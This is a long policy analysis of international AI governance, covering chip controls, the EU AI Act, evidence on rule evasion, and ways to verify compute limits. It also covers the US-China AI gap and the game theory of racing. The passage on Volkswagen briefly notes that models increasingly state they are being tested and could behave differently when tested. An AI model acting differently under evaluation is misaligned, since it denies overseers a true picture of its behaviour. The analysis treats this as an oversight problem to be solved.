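Chips are easier to control because they are physical and come from very few factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine export controls, limits on chip production and a register of chip owners. Some chips might need a renewable licence to keep working, which would give suppliers power over hardware they had already sold. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware for this is not ready.

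The United States began the largest trial of chip controls so far in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on machines in 2023. The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain computing power, though smugglers got some chips through. But the controls were never meant to bring China into an agreement. China could not have ended them by testing its models or reporting accidents, so they gave it no reason to do either. They also strongly encouraged China to build its own chips, which will weaken the effect of such controls over time.

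The Biden administration came closer to creating a club in January 2025, with a rule that sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy American AI chips freely, and most other countries faced a limit that they could raise by agreeing to match American security policies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would scrap the rule, so nobody knows how many governments would have changed their policies to get more chips.

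A government can also apply pressure through cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. Cloud access is easier to withdraw than a chip because the provider can end it at any time. The threat of losing access is strongest against countries without large data centres of their own and would have very little effect on the United States or China.

### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

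The EU already applies pressure of this kind, but to companies rather than governments. The duties its AI Act sets for frontier models cover any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU. The Act also covers some AI systems operated from abroad whose output people use in Europe.

Most leading American developers have accepted at least part of the EU's code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey EU law. American companies therefore owe safety duties to a foreign regulator even though the White House rejects global governance of AI.

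The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through markets the Brussels effect. It works best when a company finds it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. Safety testing fits this condition fairly well. If OpenAI tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe, the results also apply to the same model sold in Texas. Safeguards fit less well, since a developer could switch some of them off for customers outside Europe.

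A developer can also release a model in other markets first or keep it out of Europe altogether. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. In the simple model, the EU can threaten a company only with the loss of its European sales, so the company will leave if complying would cost more than those sales are worth.

The Act also leaves out systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so even greater market power would not extend its rules to them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions in other countries.

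### An agreement only to punish defection

In October 2026 David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a way to deter defectors without tariffs or inspectors. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests a public agreement that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed rule on AI should lose more than they gained by it. The future superintelligence would impose the punishment. If it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness and learned of the agreement, it might refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it. If it did not share those ideas, Manheim argues, building it would be even more foolish.

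This would cost the members nothing, so the usual worry about expensive sanctions does not apply. But it would deter only a government that believed the punishment would come. A government that expected to build an obedient superintelligence would also expect it to ignore the agreement. Manheim replies that the makers of an AI with no regard for broadly endorsed commitments could not trust it either, but a confident government may not accept that. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", and leaves states and companies to negotiate the actual rules, so the agreement could add a little to a treaty but not replace one.

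### When the holdout is the United States

All these methods work best against a country that needs the members more than they need it. In 2026 the leading holdout is the United States, which controls many of the means of pressure that a club would use.

Suppose, in the simple model, that the holdout's own territory makes up half of the market. No foreign government can shut it out of that half, so the members need more than 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or over four-fifths of the market outside its borders. If the holdout retaliates, every member could lose access to half of the market. A club that would easily change South Korea's policy might break up before it changed that of the United States.

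Other countries' leverage over the United States depends on what they threaten to withhold. They have little leverage through computing power, because most of it is in the United States. They have much more as customers, since roughly three-quarters of the world economy is outside the United States. They also have strong leverage through the supply chain for AI chips, which relies on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and specialised memory from two South Korean companies.

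A coalition of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in theory stop most American companies from getting new AI chips, but this seems very unlikely. All four depend on the United States for their defence, and their chip companies earn much of their income from American customers. Dutch chipmaking machines also contain essential American parts. Many governments in the supply chain have instead joined Pax Silica, the American partnership meant to secure it.

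Europe's best way to put pressure on outside states is through its market, but Washington has threatened to retaliate over European technology rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. The threat was serious because European firms need American chips and cloud services. The EU has nevertheless kept its rules for frontier models, perhaps because the leading American developers had mostly agreed to work with them.

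China has less power as a customer, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, but it has more as a supplier. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and chip-making equipment. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. A rival can therefore press the United States into changing its behaviour, at least if that rival is willing to accept harm to itself. But China used its power to protect its own trade. It has shown no sign of using that power to make American companies test their models, and might not want to invite the same demand.

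Trade law is a smaller obstacle than retaliation. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to treat the same product differently according to which member it comes from, but they make exceptions for protecting life and health and for national security. Trager and colleagues think restrictions on AI would probably qualify if they reduced the danger and no milder measure would be enough. The scheme must also be fair. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, a 2026 proposal, cites a dispute over an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles. The WTO's judges required the United States to admit shrimp from countries that protected turtles equally well by other methods. An AI club would likewise need to accept an American system that worked as well as its own, even if the United States never joined.

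A flat tariff on all American goods would be much harder to defend, and Nordhaus accepts that his version would need new trade rules. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges, so either side could avoid a final ruling by appealing a loss.

Europe has tried to impose a rule on unwilling great powers before. From 2012 it required airlines to hold permits for the carbon emissions of all flights to and from its airports. The EU's highest court had upheld the scheme. China told its airlines not to comply and held up orders for Airbus planes, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to bar American airlines from taking part. Before the end of 2012, the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for flights to and from other continents.

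The governments that had objected then negotiated. In 2016 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization agreed on a global scheme under which airlines offset some of the growth in their emissions. The scheme was much weaker than the European rule, and Europe's threat may be only partly responsible for it, because talks had begun before the dispute. For AI, a comparable result might be that the US government accepts a duty to report serious incidents, in place of European checks that it would fight.

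## Whether firms and states evade rules, and whether they are caught

If the American government accepted a duty to report serious AI incidents, other countries would still want a way to check that it reported all of them. Supporters of light rules expect so much evasion that such agreements would achieve little. States and companies have indeed hidden serious violations for years, but outsiders with good instruments have also exposed violations and helped to end them.

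### Companies and the EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of the EU's code for general-purpose models. They include large American developers, as well as Mistral AI in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Cohere in Canada. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The code is voluntary, so Meta did not evade a rule by refusing to sign it, and the company must still show by other means that it obeys the Act. Signing does not prove that a developer complies. The Commission has also had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence yet about how many developers obey the Act.

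### Products withheld from Europe

A company can lawfully avoid a European rule by keeping its product out of Europe. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* gives examples. Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and its chatbots reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Google's AI Overviews, which put a generated answer above the search results, arrived nine months late and only in some member states. The companies say they are being careful about European law. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says many European policymakers suspect them of delaying launches to make a political point.

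*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies released 11% of them late or not at all in the EU, compared with 7% in Britain (Figueiredo, 2026). Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of late release or non-release, and the usual obstacle was data protection law. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

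Britain's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, so the text of the law does not explain the gap. GovAI thinks European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, faster guidance could have brought some products to Europe sooner without weakening privacy.

American policy has kept models from Europeans too. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the first release of a new model to the United States. Anthropic shut off all access to two models because it could not reliably comply with an American restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

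### Moving the company or moving the work

No leading developer is known to have moved to another country to escape safety rules. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's restructuring. That dispute was about charity law, however, and OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but observers mostly linked the move to American restrictions on Chinese AI companies.

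A frontier developer would gain little from moving, because the EU's duties apply to any model sold in Europe, wherever its developer is based. The AI Act may even cover some models that a company never releases publicly, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Moving would also separate the company from its investors and many of its staff.

Moving a single training run is much easier. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Fortune (2025) summarised. American law restricts the sale of these chips to China but generally allows Chinese companies to rent them abroad, so the engineers may not have broken any rule. A treaty that limited training would have to cover rented computers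 as well as owned ones.

### What Europe's privacy law did to companies

Economists have studied another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for much longer than the AI Act. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and covers companies anywhere that handle the personal data of people in the EU.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. About a third of the available apps disappeared as GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. Using a model of how developers enter the market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

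Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, replied that Google had been deleting outdated and low-quality apps at the same time. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, well over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable fall, although the law applied there too. Janßen and colleagues had no group of unaffected apps for comparison, so they could not easily separate the effect of the law from the effect of Google's deletions.

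Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already left the market, but it still suggests that the law drove out some apps, though probably far fewer than a third.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, made a better comparison. They used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare changes at European firms with changes at similar American firms in the same industries, which removes trends that affected both groups. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than they would have if they had followed the American firms' trend. This is roughly what would be expected if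 data had become 22% more expensive. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which fits the complaint that regulation favours big companies. Demirer and colleagues did not measure lost innovation or the benefits of privacy, and they left out multinational companies.

Other evidence suggests that many app developers complied poorly. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), an earlier study by Kollnig, Binns and others, examined about a million Android apps from 2017 and another million from 2020. The share containing code linked to at least one tracking company rose from 88% to 91%. Tracking can be legal if users consent, so the rise does not prove that developers broke the law, but one might have expected a law restricting the use of personal data to reduce tracking.

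A regulator can watch ten frontier developers fairly closely but not millions of apps, and those developers can afford to comply. The privacy studies are therefore a better guide to what would happen if AI rules spread to small companies. In a survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of developers at small European technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, and 60% said they had not.

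### Cheating on a test

Close regulatory scrutiny does not always stop a large company from cheating. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the tests. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company admitted the deception the next year. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

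The regulators had tested the cars under conditions the company could predict. A dishonest AI developer could similarly submit one version of a model for testing and deploy another. An honest developer's model might also behave differently when tested, since the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models more often stated that they were being tested. Inspectors in both industries need a way to check that products behave the same in use as they do in tests.

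### The Soviet biological weapons programme

States have cheated on a larger scale. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies. At about the time it joined, it began greatly expanding its secret germ weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that pretended to do civilian research.

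The convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders could not visit the site to check. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

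This is the best historical case for doubting a treaty on AI, because a great power cheated for about 17 years while its rivals, at least officially, kept to the rules. But it is evidence about a treaty without verification. Governments later negotiated inspections for the convention, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared they would expose its companies' secrets.

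### North Korea and the missing response

In North Korea's case, inspectors detected signs of evasion early. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. They analysed samples and found that it had probably separated plutonium more often than it had declared. They asked to see two more sites, and North Korea responded in March 1993 by announcing that it would leave the treaty.

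In June 1993, North Korea suspended its decision to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. That agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until that year.

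Verification gave other governments 14 years' warning before the test. The negotiated freeze held back plutonium production for eight of those years, but no government was willing to do what was needed to stop the programme for good, and better inspections would not have changed that.

North Korea is also the only country that has left the treaty, out of about 190 members. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have found secret nuclear weapons work in only a handful of other members, including Iraq and Libya. Other members may have had programmes that nobody discovered.

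### The CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol dealt with cheating more successfully. Its members had agreed that by 2010 they would stop producing CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of the gas had risen by about 25% since 2012. Old foam and refrigerators could not explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

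The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam manufacturers in China who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

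The Chinese government inspected the foam industry and acted against illegal producers. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the increase, and global emissions had also fallen sharply. Scientists expected the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

It helped that CFC-11 drifts across borders and stays in the atmosphere for decades, so monitors could detect it without China's permission. It also helped that the violators were companies that their government had little reason to protect. Even so, the gas had been escaping for about six years before this became publicly known. That delay was tolerable because ozone damage depends on total emissions over many years.

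### Smuggled AI chips

American export controls provide the best evidence so far on evasion of a binding rule on AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many restricted chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Because the chips differ in power, it counts them in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

Indictments and press reports alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or had disappeared. To estimate the real total, Epoch AI adjusted this number for exaggerated claims and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had probably detected about a quarter of the smuggling, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It also separately estimated the total from the number of Chinese dealers and how much each typically sold. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. This agreement is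 somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend heavily on guesses.

For comparison with Epoch AI's combined estimate, China made or legally imported chips equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

| Estimate | Smuggled chips, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's compute | Share of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 19% | 1% |
| Median | 660,000 | 35% | 3% |
| High | 1.6 million | 57% | 7% |

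The share depends on what else counts as Chinese compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes computers that Chinese companies rent abroad and puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate would be a little under a quarter of that total. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024 alone, with a range from 1% to 40%.

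Trade records also suggest heavy smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips in just six months of public records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

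The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged people connected with the company over the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which allegedly sent most of them on to China. On 8 December they added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, and described the role of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group used dummy servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant is awaiting trial, and the other two are at large.

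Epoch AI had counted Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, and together they made up almost 90% of the alleged diversions. If the prosecutors are right about the connection, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

The controls have failed to stop a lot of smuggling, but they have still had an effect. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that share had been falling. The controls could therefore still keep China's total well below America's, though if they were meant to keep every advanced chip away from the Chinese army, they have probably failed.

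The smuggling rate is also a poor guide to how much smuggling would occur under a treaty that China had joined. China has not promised to enforce American export controls, and Chinese law does not forbid dealers from selling the chips. Under a treaty, Chinese police, too, would have a duty to look for smugglers.

### The traces of a large training run

A single chip is small enough to smuggle, but a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. At the speed assumed earlier for MIRI's draft treaty, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take about 13,000 H100s three months. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 18 megawatts, about as much as 15,000 American homes.

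Someone has to buy those chips from one of very few suppliers, find the electricity, and construct or convert a building with heavy cooling. Engineers have to run the project, and some of them will know what they are training. Each step leaves records or witnesses. The biggest frontier projects are much larger than this example, so they are much harder to hide.

But customs checks alone would not be enough. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, the smuggled chips could supply about fifty runs of this size at once. Even if officials had stopped nine out of ten, the rest could have supplied five.

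*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would need no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. In future, inspectors might be able to check a chip's location remotely by having it exchange signals with servers in known places, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. That would work only if nobody could tamper with the chip or copy the secret key that identifies it.

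### Checking what the chips are doing

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal how their owner uses them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must confirm both that declared computers are doing what their owner claims and that no large group of undeclared computers exists. They interviewed 18 experts and describe six methods for verification, which they call layers.

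| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of its work | Engineers have not solved the security problems, and some old chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides trust examine data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips are working | Inspectors also need secure computers to repeat samples of the work |
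| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Governments could set up the methods that rely on people fairly quickly. Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal, though he defected only after the Soviet programme had been running for many years. The technical methods could be more precise and would let inspectors check compliance without seeing a company's code. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until engineers have made much more progress.

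Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting that could combine several of these methods. Suppose a declared data centre has 20,000 H100s, which gives it about 1.8 million chip-days of computing to account for over three months. The owner declares work that used 1.7 million, and inspectors confirm this by repeating a random sample of the work on secure computers. At most 100,000 chip-days remain unexplained. A banned run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.2 million, so the inspectors can rule one out at that site without knowing what every chip did.

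They would also need to know that a model submitted for testing was the one in use. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show how someone might exploit a weak check. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the test and the finished model in a protected part of the chip that confirms which code and weights it has loaded. But existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined government.

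### Combining weak methods

No single method has to be very reliable if a country can combine several. Suppose there are five, and each has a 30% chance of detecting a violation. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

so the chance that at least one detects it is about 83%.

The chance of detection is much lower if the methods tend to fail together. Suppose half of all violators are too careful for any of the five methods to catch, and the other half are careless enough that each method has a 60% chance of catching them. Each method still catches 30% of all violators, but the five together catch just under half. If every method depended on the same source of information, all five together would catch only 30%, the same as one alone.

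Baker and colleagues call their six methods largely independent. That seems fair for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less convincing for whistleblowers, interviews and spies, which all depend on someone who knows the secret choosing to reveal it or carelessly letting it slip.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the five wrongly flags an honest country in 5% of years, that country has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in any year. Governments would need a way to settle these cases, such as a prompt inspection, or they would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

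The speed of detection matters as much as its probability. A 10% chance each year of exposing a secret programme gives an 83% chance of exposing it within 17 years, about as long as the Soviet programme escaped full exposure. A training run might take three months. If the model were dangerous, inspectors would have to detect the violation during training or soon afterwards, much faster than anyone traced the CFC-11 or noticed Volkswagen's software.

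Detection deters a violation only if the penalty that follows outweighs the gain. To deter a calculating government, the penalty must be more than about 1.2 times the gain if the chance of detection is 83%, and more than 3.3 times if the chance is 30%. North Korea pursued nuclear weapons despite near-certain detection because it valued them more than it feared the consequences.

### Limits that verification cannot escape

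Better algorithms and cheaper hardware will make evasion harder to detect. If governments lower their compute limits to keep pace, inspectors will have to look for smaller, less visible projects.

Open-weight models are a different problem because people who download them do not have to train them from scratch. Inspectors at the largest data centres would not see most later uses.

Many of the proposed verification mechanisms also do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many agreements fairly soon if they allowed enough physical access, but say most of the methods they describe need years of research first. Baker and colleagues add that verification cannot show whether governments chose the right rule. Inspectors might prove that every country stayed below an agreed compute limit and still miss a dangerous model because the limit was too high.

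### How much evasion a rule can survive

For many rules, the benefit falls roughly in proportion to the amount of evasion. Suppose full compliance would be worth B, the rule costs C, and a share *e* of the harmful activity escapes it. The rule is still worthwhile if

(1 − *e*) × B > C

If a rule's benefit under full compliance would be four times its cost, the rule is worth having as long as less than three-quarters of the activity escapes it. That share must include any work that moves to evaders because of the rule. A ban that closed one factory and led another of the same size to double its output would achieve nothing, even if most companies obeyed.

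Incident reporting probably belongs to this group. If developers hid 30% of their serious incidents, governments would still learn from the other 70%, although the hidden ones might be the most important. Rules on containment and testing also make accidents less likely at each company that follows them, whatever the others do. Even a control that is evaded as much as the one on chips can slow a rival's progress. For these rules, the evidence of evasion is a reason to improve enforcement and keep costs down. Evasion would have to be far worse to justify having no rule.

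If supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right that one violation could kill everyone, even rare violations would matter. Suppose ten countries or companies are able to break the ban, and each has a 1% chance of trying in any year. On average, they would make two attempts over 20 years. Whether the ban holds depends on whether other countries can detect and stop each attempt in time.

| Attempts stopped in time | Chance that the ban holds for 20 years |
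|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 83% | 71% |
| 99% | 98% |

Even if five independent methods together had an 83% chance of detecting a violation, the chance of catastrophe over 20 years would be 29%, and that assumes governments act on every warning, which they did not do with North Korea. A ban might still be better than no ban if the risk without one would be 60%, and it could buy time for research that makes a violation less deadly. But to rely on such a ban for decades, governments would need to stop nearly every attempt within months, and no inspection system has yet been shown to be capable of that.

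## Whether restraint by some hands the lead to others

A rule can work despite a lot of evasion and still backfire if it slows careful countries and lets a less careful one overtake them. American officials often make this argument about China. The argument's strength depends on the size of the American lead and on what each government expects the winner to gain.

### The size of the American lead

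Estimates from 2026 of the American lead over China in AI vary widely, partly because they measure different things. CAISI, the US government's testing body, estimates how long ago American models reached the level of a new Chinese one. It tested DeepSeek V4 in May, and two months later published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from a Beijing company. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, compares test scores instead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports its latest figure. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, gave a later estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

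| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| July | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3%, down from 9% in May |
| October | Zhang Yaqin | 2 to 3 months |
| November | Dan Wang | 6 to 9 months |

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Most newer estimates in months fall within that range. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

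The percentages are harder to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at only 2.7% in the spring (Caixin Global, 2026), when Bloomberg Intelligence still put it at 9% or more. The measured gap depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on school mathematics competition problems, so that test could hardly show a gap. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

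A single impressive release can mislead for the same reason. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. Axios covered the release under the title *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing bodies, found that Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models got through 28.5. In tasks on attacking browser software, the American models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

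Chinese models seem likely to trail the leading models by four to nine months in general ability, though they are level in some kinds of work and well behind in others. Epoch AI found that open-weight models from all countries have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If a government holds back a dangerous ability, anyone may soon be able to download a model with a similar one.

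### What a delay would cost

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months. This estimate still fits the measurements, but it is for a complete halt by one country while the other continues at full speed.

A safety review would shorten the lead much less. Suppose the American lead is six months and a law requiring review delays every release by two months. The first delayed release cuts the lead to four months. Later models also come out two months late, but the time between releases doesn't change, so the lead stays at four months. It would shrink further if the delay reduced developers' income enough that they invested less, or if it stopped them from using a new model to help build the next one.

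Chinese AI development might also slow if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap between the two countries would become in that case. They separate the abilities that Chinese companies develop with their own chips, staff and data from those they get from the United States, for example through smuggled chips. They focus particularly on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Chinese companies would have less to distil if American companies stopped releasing better models.

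The effect on the lead is easy to calculate. If the United States pauses for *T* months and China advances at a share *v* of its usual speed, a lead of *G* months falls to

*G* − *v* × *T*

A six-month pause would erase a six-month lead over China if China kept advancing at full speed, but would leave three months of it if China advanced at half speed.

Nobody knows the true value of *v*. In July Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for the rapid progress of its Chinese rivals and asked for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By September American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. But analysts also credited the companies' efficiency (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*), which a pause in the United States would not remove. Anthropic competes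 with these companies, so it has an interest in the explanation that supports tighter controls.

Catching up is also easier than overtaking. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, and they think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. A Chinese company that caught up with American developers during a pause would have nobody left to copy and far fewer chips for its own experiments. A short pause could therefore end the United States' lead without giving China a lasting one.

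### Two kinds of race

How willing a government should be to risk its lead depends on how valuable it thinks winning would be. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| This country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
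| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would each get if neither raced.

In the trust dilemma, a country does better to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Let *p* be the chance it gives to that. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when

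4*p* > 1 + 2*p*

or when *p* is more than 50%.

The games differ only in what a country gets from racing alone. It gets 5 if it expects to control its superintelligence and use it to dominate its rival, and 3 if it thinks victory could end in disaster. If losing control of the system scores −15, for example, a 10% chance of losing control lowers the expected value of winning from 5 to 3. Any chance above 5% lowers it below 4, which is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Governments that disagree about strategy may therefore mostly disagree about whether engineers can control what they build.

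### The case for racing

America's AI Action Plan says the winner of the race will set the world's standards. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they, rather than authoritarian governments, can shape the rules for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicting that countries that have superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't". Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI first.

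If Aschenbrenner is right, a country that trusted its rival and lost the race could never recover, while one that raced unnecessarily would lose only some safety and money. Racing would then be the cautious choice for anyone who thinks superintelligence is easy to control.

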